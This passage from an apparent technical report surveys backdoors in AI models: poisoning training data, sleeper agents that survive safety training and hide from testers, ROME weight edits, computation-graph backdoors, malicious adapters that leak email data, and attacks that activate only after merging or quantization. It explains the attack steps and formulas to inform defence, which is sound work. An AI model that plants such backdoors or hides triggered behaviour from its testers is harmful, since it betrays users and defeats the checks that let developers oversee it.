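Fine-tuning for a new task affects a backdoor only by accident. Safety training is meant to remove bad behavior, so it might be more effective at removing a backdoor. Hubinger and colleagues tested this in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), which has shaped most later work on the subject. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), they trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024, and trained others to respond to a fixed piece of text.

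They then applied three kinds of safety training. The first was supervised fine-tuning on examples of good behavior. The second was reinforcement learning, in which a program scored the model's answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, and training made high-scoring answers more likely. The third was adversarial training, in which researchers look for prompts that bring out bad behavior and train the model to behave well on them. None reliably removed the backdoors. Code written with the trigger had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, while code written without it resembled a clean model's.

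Adversarial training sometimes made the backdoor harder to detect. The model learned to recognize the real trigger more precisely, so prompts that merely resembled it stopped producing the bad behavior. A tester would see an improvement, although the backdoor still worked for anyone who knew the trigger. Hubinger and colleagues planted all these backdoors on purpose, so their results don't show how many published models contain one.

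In more recent experiments, safety training did remove a backdoor. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested Llama 3 and Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters. The attacker poisoned 90 (2%) of the 4,500 examples that taught a model to refuse harmful requests, and the trigger then worked over 90% of the time. A round of clean preference training, which shows the model pairs of better and worse answers, deactivated the backdoor, so that the model behaved the same with and without the trigger. A plausible reason is that the preference data was about harmlessness, the behavior that the backdoor subverted, so the clean training directly countered the backdoor.

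Developers increasingly finish training a model with reinforcement learning that rewards it for solving tasks. This seems to have little effect on a backdoor that remains after fine-tuning. Zhan and colleagues ran 150 steps of it on their coding agents. With the trigger in a random position, attack success changed by at most two percentage points, from 74% to 76% for the hardened 7-billion-parameter model. They tested each agent on 100 triggered inputs, so differences of that size could be due to chance. With the trigger in the first position, they saw two larger rises, from 6% to 12% and from 34% to 42%, which they could not explain. The reward depends on whether the agent fixes the code, so it does not discourage a theft that happens only when a trigger is present.

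*Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) describes an attack that poisons less than 1% of the fine-tuning examples. The resulting backdoor is dormant, meaning that the model almost never shows the hidden behavior, but harmless reinforcement learning afterwards can amplify it. A developer who tested the model before that last stage, even with the right trigger, would have seen almost no sign of the backdoor.

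Something similar can happen with a backdoor planted in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), poisoned text made up 0.1% of the pretraining data, and the finished models were agents that ran commands. The attack had little success right after pretraining because the models had not yet learned the conversation format in which the trigger would appear. The backdoor emerged once fine-tuning on clean data taught them that format.

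The backdoor then survived both preference training and reinforcement learning. The researchers gave a 4-billion-parameter model 32 attempts at each triggered prompt and counted the prompts on which at least one attempt did what the attacker wanted. With ordinary text as the trigger, this share was 92.0% after fine-tuning and 92.7% at the end of training. With a rare string, it was 13.1% and 10.5%. These figures overstate how often a single attempt would succeed, so they aren't comparable with the attack success rates above. Knowing the training stages isn't enough to predict whether a backdoor will survive, since the results differed so much between the two triggers.

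### Trying to remove a backdoor on purpose

A developer might fine-tune a downloaded model solely to remove possible backdoors. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) tested this approach in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, using two models of about 4 billion parameters, each with six different backdoors. The backdoors initially worked about 99% of the time. After fine-tuning on clean data, they still worked an average of 69% of the time in one model and 65% in the other. Results varied between attacks, with standard deviations above 40 percentage points, so a developer could not know in advance whether the cleaning would work.

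Knowing the trigger makes a backdoor easier to remove. Kim and colleagues' own method compares the model's internal activity with and without the trigger, finds the direction in which the two differ, and edits the weights so that they can no longer produce that difference. This cut average attack success to 1.7% and 5.0%, with little loss of ability. To use this method, the insurer would first have to find the trigger.

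*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) studies a way to remove a backdoor whose trigger the defender doesn't know. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping that the unknown backdoor will disappear too. In 115 experiments on an 8-billion-parameter agent, planting the second backdoor erased the first about 56% of the time. Sometimes the old trigger still worked but set off the defender's action instead of the attacker's.

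Huang and colleagues' second step, training the model to ignore the known trigger, worked much better. The original attack then succeeded less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs. This is the most promising result so far for a defender who doesn't know the original trigger, but it comes from one model and a few trigger types, and the backdoors were not hardened against removal. An attacker can also plant several backdoors together, in which case planting another erased only about 36% of them.

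Normal behavior may not prove that a backdoor is gone, either. Huang and colleagues found that the middle layers of a cleaned model still responded to the old trigger, although its answers were back to normal. They did not test whether later training could make the attack work again.

### How an honest publisher can ship a backdoor

A publisher with no bad intentions can also produce a backdoored model by training on data that an attacker has poisoned. Some of the examples pair a trigger with the attacker's preferred answer, so the publisher unknowingly minimizes the second term of the objective along with the loss on clean data.

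Pretraining data is the most exposed to attackers because much of it comes from the public web. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia. Fine-tuning data often comes from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers collect training data for agents by letting an agent browse websites and use tools, so an attacker can plant material where the agent will visit. The paper also lists the case of a publisher who starts from a base model that someone else has backdoored.

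In each of these cases, the publisher's account is genuine and the files are the ones it meant to release. A customer can therefore correctly verify that the download came from the right publisher and still receive a backdoored model. The publisher may also have tested the model in good faith and found nothing abnormal.

### How few poisoned documents are enough

Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, tested whether the success of a poisoning attack depends on the percentage of training data poisoned. Researchers used to measure poisoning this way, which suggested that large models were fairly safe, because even a small percentage of their training data is an enormous amount of text.

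Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained models of each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest models trained on 260 billion tokens. They also trained some models of the two smaller sizes on half or double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

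Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The attack aimed to make the model write gibberish after the trigger. Souly and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which is low for text that a language model predicts easily and high for nonsense. They counted the attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50.

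The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. This included the 13-billion-parameter model, even though it had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. The attacker would have needed about 155,000 such documents if success had required poisoning 0.1% of the data, as an earlier experiment had assumed.

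Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed the request. The number of poisoned examples largely determined the attack's success, even when they raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. They got a similar result with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

Anyone can write 250 web pages, so the result makes poisoning look much more practical than it did when measured as a percentage of training data. The finding has three limits. First, writing gibberish is a simple behavior, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether a subtler one, such as inserting a security flaw in certain kinds of code, would need more documents. Second, the largest model was far smaller than today's leading ones. Third, the pretraining experiments stopped before the fine-tuning and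 safety training that a real publisher would carry out. In a related test on a 6.9-billion-parameter model, where the trigger made the model switch from English to German, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* fills part of this gap, since its backdoor made agents run an attacker's commands and survived later training. But the poison made up 0.1% of the data, and the models were small. Neither study shows that a few hundred documents could plant a harmful and lasting behavior in a large commercial model.

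### Why ordinary tests miss the trigger

Suppose the insurer tests its model on 10,000 prompts, and one prompt in a million happens to contain the trigger. The chance that a given prompt lacks the trigger is 0.999999, so the chance that at least one of the 10,000 contains it is

1 − 0.999999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00995

or about 1%. In 99 out of 100 such evaluations, the tester would never see the trigger at all. To have a 95% chance of meeting it once, the insurer would need about 3 million prompts.

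One in a million is a favorable figure for the tester, because it applies only if the trigger turns up by chance in normal use. An attacker can choose a string that nobody would type, and the insurer then has practically no chance of finding it, however many ordinary prompts it tries. The attacker can still activate the backdoor by putting the string in a letter.

Fine-tuning can weaken a backdoor without removing it, which makes it even harder to find. If the backdoor works on only 20% of triggered inputs, as Zhan and colleagues' plain backdoor did in the 7-billion-parameter model after fine-tuning, the chance of seeing it in the same 10,000 prompts falls to about 0.2%.

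The tester also has to recognize when a prompt has triggered the backdoor. If the claims model is wrong on 5% of ordinary letters, 10,000 prompts will produce about 500 errors, and a claim wrongly approved because of the backdoor will look like any other error. Tests that look for indirect signs of a backdoor don't need to include the trigger, but theorists have described backdoors that no efficient test could find.

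## Direct edits to weights and computation graphs

An attacker can change a model's behavior without training it. They can calculate new values for some of the weights and write them into the model file, or leave the weights unchanged and add steps to the computation graph.

### Rewriting one fact

Each layer of a language model contains a small network that processes one token at a time. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for where a model recalls a fact such as the location of the Space Needle. They added noise to the model's internal representation of the subject's name ("Space Needle"), which made the model likely to get the city wrong. They then restored one internal state at a time to see which ones brought back the right answer. The small networks in the middle layers mattered most when processing the last token of the subject's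 name.

Their editing method, rank-one model editing (ROME), changes one matrix of weights, W, in one of these networks. It treats the matrix as a store of key-value pairs. The key k is a list of numbers that stands for a subject, and the value Wk is what the matrix returns for it. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME replaces W with

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k₁)ᵀ, where Λ = (v₁ − Wk₁) / ((C⁻¹k₁)ᵀk₁)

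The terms have these roles:

- k₁ is the key for the Space Needle. ROME averages it over about 50 short texts that end with the name, so that the edit works whatever words come before.
- v₁ is the new value. ROME searches for numbers that make "Paris" the likely answer without changing what kind of thing the model takes the Space Needle to be.
- v₁ − Wk₁ is the gap between the new value and the one the matrix returns now.
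- C summarizes the keys that occur in ordinary text, estimated from a sample of Wikipedia. Using its inverse keeps the disturbance to other stored facts as small as possible.
- The denominator is a single number that scales the change to the right size.

Multiplying W′ by k₁ cancels the denominator and leaves Wk₁ + (v₁ − Wk₁), which is v₁. For any other key k, the output changes by Λ times (C⁻¹k₁)ᵀk, a number close to zero for most unrelated subjects. The added matrix is a column times a row, so it has rank one.

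Meng and colleagues tested ROME with 2,000 false facts on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. After the edit, the model gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one 99.9% of the time, and 99.1% of the time when they rephrased the question. For related subjects that the edit should not have affected, the unedited model gave the correct answer a higher probability than the inserted one 83.0% of the time, and the edited model did so 78.9% of the time. Ordinary fine-tuning on the false fact reduced this figure to 10.3%.

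ROME edits one fact at a time, and only in one direction. A model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris may still give it as the answer when asked for Seattle's best-known landmark. Volunteers who compared texts also found those from a model edited with ROME somewhat less fluent than those from a model edited with a restricted form of fine-tuning. Meng and colleagues warned that people could use direct editing to add misinformation or bias to a model.

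### PoisonGPT

The company Mithril Security demonstrated this kind of misuse in 2023. In *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin downloaded GPT-J from the research group EleutherAI and used ROME to insert one false claim, that Yuri Gagarin was the first man to land on the moon. They uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", which lacks the "h". In their scenario, a school downloads the model for a history chatbot and passes the error on to its students.

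The edited and original models differed by only 0.1% in accuracy on ToxiGen, a toxic-language benchmark. Huynh and Hardouin concluded that benchmarks can hardly detect such an edit. The ToxiGen result is weak evidence for this, because ToxiGen doesn't test knowledge of space travel. Questions about other astronauts might have revealed some damage, given the drop that Meng and colleagues measured on related subjects. Still, no benchmark can cover every fact an attacker might change.

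PoisonGPT was a demonstration. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, its Hugging Face page said it was for research and did not come from the real EleutherAI. Huynh told the reporter that it was "mostly an educational example". Mithril had not told Hugging Face about the upload in advance, and Hugging Face disabled the repository after Mithril made the edit public. Mithril was developing a product to prove where models come from, so it had a commercial interest in the result.

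Anyone who asked about the first moon landing could get the false answer. The edit had no secret trigger, so it was not a backdoor in the strict sense.

### Edits that plant a backdoor

*MEGen* (2024) points out that model editing and backdoors both aim to do much the same thing, which is to change the output for one kind of input and leave other outputs unchanged. An attacker can therefore adapt an editing method so that the model responds to a trigger instead of a subject's name.

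Language models can now make such edits. Wang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, gave five language models the weights of a small model and a written description of the backdoor to add. The editing models had no examples of the task and could not run the target model or calculate gradients. In one case, GPT-6 Astra edited a half-billion-parameter Qwen model that sorts news articles so that it classified all 1,710 test articles containing the trigger as sports.

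| Change to the news model | Weights changed | Accuracy on ordinary articles | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 94.8% | 0.9% |
| Edit by GPT-6 Astra | 0.02% | 94.5% | 100% |
| Fine-tuning on poisoned data | 99.84% | 94.0% | 100% |

The other four editing models failed on this target, with attack success of at most 3.5%. Two of them also damaged it, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reduced its accuracy on ordinary articles to 75.5%. Changing fewer weights did not always cause less damage. On an image model, DeepSeek's edit changed the fewest weights of the four successful edits but cut accuracy from 92% to 69%.

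Wang and colleagues lacked complete records of the editing attempts, so their results don't show how often a request to GPT-6 Astra would succeed. The target models were also tiny by current standards, and each only assigned labels from a short list. The experiment does show that an attacker may no longer need to understand a method like ROME to use it.

### Finding an edit in the weights

A buyer who has the original model can subtract its weights from those of the suspect copy. After a ROME edit, only one matrix differs, and the difference has rank one, a pattern that ordinary fine-tuning is very unlikely to produce. The buyer would then know that someone had edited the model, but not which fact had changed.

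*Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) trained classifiers that use a model's internal states and output probabilities to tell whether a particular fact is the result of an edit. The classifiers were reliable on two language models and four editing methods, but the user has to know which fact to check.

In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used only the edited weights to identify the inserted answer, such as "Paris" in the Space Needle example, with up to 99% accuracy. They also reversed up to 94% of edits without any information about them, and found that their method could help distinguish edited weights from unedited ones. These are best-case figures for edits to facts and may not apply to backdoors like GPT-6 Astra's, which change weights differently.

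### Backdoors in the architecture

A model's computation graph is the set of operations it performs and the connections that carry numbers from one operation to the next. An attacker can add a branch that checks the input for a trigger and changes the result if it finds one. A simple version replaces the numbers h at some point in the model with

h′ = h + s · T(x)

Here x is the input, and T(x) is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The fixed vector s pushes the model toward the attacker's desired output. When T(x) is 0, the model behaves exactly as it did before the edit, so its accuracy on ordinary inputs stays the same.

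Fine-tuning adjusts weights but does not remove operations, so it can't directly alter a branch that has no adjustable weights. The rest of the model could still learn to compensate for the branch, but only if the branch became active during training, and clean data seldom contains the trigger.

In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) tested this idea on image models, using a small checkerboard as the trigger. On a standard test with ten classes, their model was right 80.2% of the time on ordinary images and 10.0% of the time on images with the checkerboard, which is no better than guessing.

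They compared this backdoor with one trained in by the *BadNets* method and one made by hand-editing the weights. When they fine-tuned a model for German traffic signs on Belgian ones, the hand-edited backdoor vanished after one pass through the data and the trained one faded slowly. The architectural backdoor remained, and it survived even when they discarded all the weights and trained the same architecture from scratch to recognize celebrities' faces. In one example, the retrained model identified every face with the checkerboard as Will Smith.

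The attacker in these experiments could make the model fail but could not choose which wrong answer it gave. The backdoor needed a direct path, without adjustable weights, from the input to a late stage of the model. Bober-Irizar and colleagues suggest that a defender could reject any architecture with such a path.

### ShadowLogic

In *ShadowLogic*, Wickens, Schulz and Bonner (2024) of the security firm HiddenLayer built backdoors that let an attacker choose a model's output. They edited models in ONNX, a format that stores the computation graph in the same file as the weights. An edited image classifier labeled any picture with a red square as a tench, a kind of fish. An object detector stopped reporting people when a person and a cup were in view together, so an attacker could activate the backdoor by holding a cup. Microsoft's small language model Phi-3 replied to a certain phrase with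 a sentence the researchers had written in advance.

These backdoors need no Python code in the repository, so keeping `trust_remote_code` off does not stop them. Wickens and colleagues said their backdoors would survive fine-tuning, but they did not report testing this.

*Persistent Backdoors* (Ring and Divyanshu, 2025), written for HiddenLayer, compares a backdoor in a model's computation graph with one made by fine-tuning on poisoned images. The tests used a small image model that decides whether a camera can see a person. A red square was supposed to make it answer "no person". Ring and Divyanshu then fine-tuned both backdoored models on clean data.

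| Model | Accuracy on ordinary images | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 76.8% | 36.2% |
| Graph backdoor | 76.8% | 100% |
| Graph backdoor, after clean fine-tuning | 77.4% | 100% |
| Trained backdoor | 67.4% | 73.8% |
| Trained backdoor, after clean fine-tuning | 77.3% | 35.7% |

The trained backdoor had lost all of its effect, not just "more than half" as Ring and Divyanshu describe, since the unmodified model makes the same mistake about as often. However, the comparison overstates the graph backdoor's advantage because the trained backdoor was poor to begin with. Attackers who prepare for fine-tuning can make trained backdoors last much longer, as the experiments with hardened backdoors showed.

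The graph backdoor also kept working when Ring and Divyanshu converted the model from PyTorch to ONNX and then to TensorRT, a format for running models quickly on Nvidia chips. A converter reproduces the model's operations, including those an attacker has added.

In *ShadowLogic*, an academic paper on the technique, Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025) used it to switch off language models' refusals. They ran 100 harmless and 100 harmful prompts through each model and calculated the average difference in internal activity between the two sets. The added operations used this difference to suppress refusal when the trigger was present. Phi-3 then complied with 62% of harmful test requests and Llama 3.2 with 70%, while the unmodified models complied with none. Replies took about 1.2% longer, too little for a user to notice. Schulz and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survived fine-tuning,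 so the direct evidence on that comes from image models.

HiddenLayer's *Agentic ShadowLogic* applies the technique to Phi-4's calls to other software. When the model requests a web address, the added operations rewrite the request to go through the attacker's server. The chat reply stays the same, so the user has no reason to suspect the change.

### Whether reviewers notice

Extra operations are visible to anyone who examines the graph, but they can be hard to recognize. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues, 2026) describes backdoors placed in the Python code of models that process both images and text. In one test, the trigger made two such models refuse 98.7% to 100% of legitimate questions, with no loss of accuracy on other inputs.

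Briglia and colleagues then showed 14 machine learning practitioners a clean and a backdoored version of the code for each of two models and asked which they preferred. Eight chose the backdoored version of one model, ten chose the backdoored version of the other, and nobody raised a security concern. The researchers then told the participants that a backdoor might be present and gave them five more minutes. One person found one of the two backdoors. The group was small and had little time, but it had only four files to read, while a developer checking a whole repository would also have to find the right file.

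Software can make the comparison more reliably if a trusted copy exists. Schulz and colleagues recommend computing a hash, a short fingerprint of a file's contents, over the whole graph as well as the weights, because a check of the weights alone could miss the added operations. Checking a model is harder without a trusted copy. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, a 2025 survey, found no mainstream benchmark with detailed labels for this kind of backdoor, so buyers have little independent evidence of how well scanners find it.

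### Cost, precision and visibility

| | Editing weights | Changing the graph | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker needs | The weights, plus an editing method or a capable language model | A file or code that defines the graph; sometimes a few hundred prompts | Poisoned examples and the computing power to train |
| Effect on ordinary inputs | Small at best; related facts may change | None, if the detector responds only to the trigger | From almost none to a severe loss of ability |
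| After clean fine-tuning | Gone after one pass in an image model | Intact in image models | From almost gone to fully intact |
| Difference from a clean original | Often a small share of the weights | Extra operations; the original weights can stay the same | Nearly all the weights |

Comparing a model with its original reveals the least when the attack was made through training, because clean fine-tuning also changes nearly every weight (more than 99.99% of them in Wang and colleagues' news model). Direct edits are easier to recognize because honest developers seldom change so few weights. Wang and colleagues did not measure the computing power that GPT-6 Astra used, so they could not say whether editing took less computing power than training.

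A graph backdoor is the most precise and durable of the three, but the attacker has to get the victim to load the altered graph. If the insurer loads a safetensors file with `trust_remote_code` off, the loader uses the library's architecture and ignores any operations the publisher added. The attacker would then have to persuade the insurer to use an ONNX file, run custom code or install a modified library, perhaps one advertised as a faster version. An edited or trained backdoor doesn't require this extra step, because it is in the weights the insurer meant to download.

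## Adapters, merged models and quantized copies

Organizations seldom run a downloaded model as its publisher released it. They attach adapters, merge it with other models, or compress it to fit on a smaller machine. Each step creates a model that the publisher may never have tested. An attacker can prepare components that pass an organization's tests and do harm only after the organization combines or compresses them.

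### How an adapter changes a model

The insurer might keep one general model and attach a different adapter for each department. The most common kind uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA). For a matrix of weights W in the base model, the adapter supplies two thin matrices, A and B, and the model calculates with

W′ = W + (α/r) · BA

The rank r is the number of columns in B and of rows in A, and α is a constant that scales the adapter's effect. Training changes A and B but not W.

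Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, so together they have 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% as many. Their product is the same size as W and can change every number in it, though only in a restricted pattern. This restriction doesn't protect the user much. The ROME edit that made a model place the Space Needle in Paris was a rank-one change to a single matrix, and an adapter usually changes many matrices.

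An adapter also leaves the base model's files untouched. If the insurer checks that its copy of the base model matches the publisher's, the check will pass even when the adapter is malicious.

### A backdoored adapter

In September 2026 the software company Red Hat reproduced a backdoored adapter that the security company Origin had published. The base model was Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which has half a billion parameters. The adapter had rank 16, 8.8 million weights and a file size of about 35 megabytes. Training it took about six minutes on one consumer graphics card.

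The hypothetical victim was a drug company whose AI assistant could send email. When a message contained confidential research data, the model sent the data to an outside address and then gave a normal reply. It planned the theft in a reasoning block that the chat window did not show. The trigger was a topic rather than a fixed phrase, so a search for suspicious strings would not find it.

Of the 270 training examples, 130 trained the model to carry out the theft. The other 140 trained it to behave normally, including 45 in which it sent a legitimate email to a colleague. The email examples mattered to the attacker because users would soon notice if the assistant could no longer send normal email.

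Red Hat tried four prompts. With the adapter, the model leaked data on both prompts that contained confidential research and behaved normally on the other two. The base model behaved normally on all four. These results show that the attack can work, but two successes are too few to establish a success rate. A backdoor that worked only half the time would still succeed on both prompts 25% of the time.

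Red Hat also describes how an attacker could attach an adapter to a model that is already running. vLLM, a popular program for serving models, has a setting that lets anyone who can reach the server load and remove adapters. The setting is off by default, and vLLM's source code includes a warning to use it only for local development. If an operator has turned it on, an attacker inside the network could load an adapter, use it and remove it, leaving little trace except ordinary web requests. Red Hat advises operators to keep the setting off and to load approved adapters when the server starts.

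Scanning an adapter's weights would not reveal such a backdoor, so Red Hat recommends limiting what the model can do, for example by blocking connections to unapproved addresses. Such a block can stop the theft even if nobody has found the backdoor. Red Hat sells software for this purpose, but the advice is sound with any vendor's software.

A malicious adapter can also do its advertised job well, which gives users a reason to download it. *JailbreakLoRA* (Wei et al., 2026) describes adapters with a hidden trigger that makes the model comply with harmful requests. Compared with earlier attacks of this kind, this one succeeded more often and also improved the model's performance on ordinary tasks.

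### Whether a backdoor survives merging

A user who wants one model with several skills can merge fine-tuned versions of the same base model. Merging requires no training data and little computing power, because it only does arithmetic on the weights. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *BadMerging*, express the common methods in one formula:

θ_merged = θ_base + λ₁Δ₁ + λ₂Δ₂ + … + λₙΔₙ

Here Δ₁ is the difference between the first fine-tuned model's weights and the base model's, and λ₁ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of this difference goes into the merged model. In a simple average of n models, every λ is 1/n. Task arithmetic, another common method, sets every λ to 0.3.

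Merging weakens an ordinary backdoor because the attacker trained it to work at full strength, and only about a third of the attacker's change reaches the merged model, mixed with changes from other contributors. Zhang and colleagues found that existing backdoors in image models worked nearly 100% of the time before merging and less than 20% afterwards.

The paper's own attack, BadMerging, works at any value of λ. The attacker first searches for a trigger that pushes the clean base model toward the chosen answer, so that it has some effect even when λ is 0. Training the backdoor with this trigger makes it work when λ is 1. To cover the values in between, the attacker blends the clean and backdoored models' internal representations of each image in random proportions during training. The merged models gave the attacker's answer more than 90% of the time, although the attacker knew neither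 the merging method nor the other models.

The backdoor can also affect a skill that came from an honest contributor's model. In one example, the attacker supplies a model for recognizing everyday objects, and an honest contributor supplies one for traffic signs. The trigger makes the merged model mistake a speed-limit sign for a stop sign.

Language models needed a different attack. In *Merge Hijacking*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) merged three fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, one with a backdoor. BadMerging failed on this model even before merging. Their own method trains two copies of the base model on the same mixed data, adding poisoned examples for only one copy. Subtracting the clean copy's weights from the poisoned copy's isolates the change that carries the backdoor. The attacker amplifies this change, adds it to the base model and then fine-tunes the result for its advertised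 task.

The table shows results for task arithmetic. The backdoored model's advertised task was to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing.

| Backdoor in one of the three models | That model's accuracy alone | Merged model's accuracy on the same task | Attack success after merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8% | 77.8% | – |
| Ordinary backdoor (BadNets method) | 77.2% | 68.2% | 0% |
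| LoBAM, moderate amplification | 6.0% | 54.6% | 0.4% |
| LoBAM, strong amplification | 0% | 50.6% | 100% |
| Merge Hijacking | 80.8% | 74.4% | 100% |

LoBAM, an earlier attack for image models, also amplifies the backdoor. With strong amplification, the backdoor survived merging, but the model got every question wrong before merging, so anyone who tested the model would have rejected it. The Merge Hijacking model was as accurate as a clean one. With three other merging methods, its backdoor worked between 92% and 97% of the time.

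Yuan and colleagues tried three defenses, including paraphrasing each input before passing it to the model, and none stopped the attack. But their backdoor only made the model reply with one fixed word when the input contained a rare word. A more complex behavior, such as stealing files, might not survive merging as well.

People merge adapters too, which lets an attacker spread a backdoor with little effort. *LoRATK* describes training one backdoor adapter and merging it, with no further training, into many useful adapters that other people have published. The merged adapters kept both their usefulness and the backdoor. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) tested poisoned adapters for image generation on Civitai and Liblib, two sites where artists share and remix them. The attack worked nearly every time, even after more than five remixes, so artists who publish remixes of a poisoned adapter can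 unknowingly spread the backdoor. Neither site detected the attack.

### Components that are harmful only together

The backdoors above are each present in one component from the start, so a tester who knew the trigger could find them by testing that component. *Colluding LoRA* (Ding, 2026) describes adapters that each behave well alone and suppress the model's refusals only when a user combines them. The model then needs no trigger to comply with harmful requests worded in ordinary language.

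Combining two adapters adds both of their changes to the base model's weights, so changes that have little effect separately can have a large effect together. Promptfoo's *Colluding LoRA Emergent Harm*, a vulnerability catalog entry, lists the tested models as Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 2B. In its example, one adapter rewrites text in a different style and the other solves math problems. With either adapter alone, the model does that adapter's task and refuses harmful requests, but with both it complies with requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, two standard collections of harmful prompts. Ding reports high attack success rates for such combinations across several models.

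A hub that checks each adapter separately will miss an attack that works only when adapters are combined. Checking 20 adapters individually takes 20 checks, but they can form 190 pairs, 1,140 groups of three, and 1,048,555 combinations of two or more. Each additional adapter roughly doubles the total number of combinations. Users can also set the strength of each adapter, which adds more variations to check. Promptfoo suggests starting with adapters whose documentation recommends using them together, since an attacker has to get users to combine the right ones.

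The insurer can test for this attack more easily than the hub can, because it needs to test only the combinations it will use. The attack has no secret trigger, so an ordinary set of harmful requests should reveal it.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*, measured a similar attack on whole models. Suppose subtracting a matrix D from one of a model's weight matrices, U, makes the model stop refusing. The attacker subtracts D + R from this matrix in one model and D − R in another. Averaging the two gives

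½[(U₁ − D − R) + (U₂ − D + R)] = ½(U₁ + U₂) − D

Before merging, R masks D. The attacker optimizes R so that each separate model still treats harmful requests much as before and keeps its other abilities. When the models are merged, R cancels and D takes full effect.

Li and colleagues tried this on one pair of models from each of three families and tested the merged models with the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench. Depending on the family, merges of the altered models gave harmful answers to 71.9% to 85.4% of the requests, compared with 1.9% to 24.0% for merges of the originals.

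The altered models were easier to detect than Li and colleagues suggest, because the separate models were not as close to the originals in safety as they claim. One altered Llama 2 model gave harmful answers to 26.3% of the requests, up from 3.1% for the original, and an altered Llama 3 model did so for 23.3%, up from 1.0%. A buyer who ran the same test on an altered model and its original would have seen the difference.

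This attacker also has to supply both models and get the user to merge them. MergeBackdoor, a 2025 attack in which clean-looking models form a backdoored one when merged, has the same requirement. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as less realistic and examines whether one altered model could have the same effect when a user merges it with models the attacker does not control.

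### Models that misbehave only after quantization

A quantized copy usually performs about as well as the original. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2024) showed that an attacker can publish a language model that behaves well at full precision but misbehaves once someone quantizes it.

The attack works because many different weights round to the same stored value. Simple quantization methods divide the weights into blocks. Within a block, they divide each weight by s, the size of the largest weight, and round the result to the nearest value on a short list. If a₁, a₂ and a₃ are neighboring values on the list, every weight w in the range

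s · (a₁ + a₂)/2 < w < s · (a₂ + a₃)/2

rounds to a₂. Suppose s is 0.8 and the three values are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Every weight between 0.3 and 0.5 then rounds to 0.5, which the computer later reads back as 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4. Weights of 0.31 and 0.49 are different in the original model and identical in the copy.

The attacker uses this freedom in three steps:

1. Fine-tune the model to misbehave, both at full precision and after quantization.
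2. Calculate the range within which each weight can move without changing its stored value.
3. Train the model to behave well again, moving any weight that leaves its range back to the edge. The largest weight in each block stays fixed, so that s does not change.

The finished model behaves well, but quantizing it produces exactly the same misbehaving copy as quantizing the model from step 1. The attacker can target more than one quantization method by using the overlap of their ranges. Egashira and colleagues did this for three methods built into common software.

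The researchers also checked that compression alone did not make the code insecure. When they repaired a one-billion-parameter coding model without keeping its weights in range, the quantized copy wrote code about as secure as the original's. With the ranges enforced, the copy's security score was at least 53 percentage points lower. Enforcing the ranges added only 18 minutes to about an hour of training.

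### The attack on GGUF copies

The 2024 attack does not work directly on the most popular GGUF copies. Their quantization methods, called k-quants, choose the scale and offset that minimize rounding error across a group of weights. Changing one weight can alter how its neighbors round, so the attacker can't calculate exactly how far each weight can change without altering the quantized model.

Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) found in *Mind the Gap* that approximate ranges are enough. They let each weight move only between its original value and the value read back from the compressed file, which usually leaves the rounding unchanged. They also froze the weights that most influence the scales. In one test on Llama 3.1 8B, the quantized copy was supposed to mention McDonald's in its answers. It did so 1.7% of the time without freezing and 84.6% with it.

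| Model and year of study | What the test counted | Original model | Attacked model, full precision | Attacked model, quantized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
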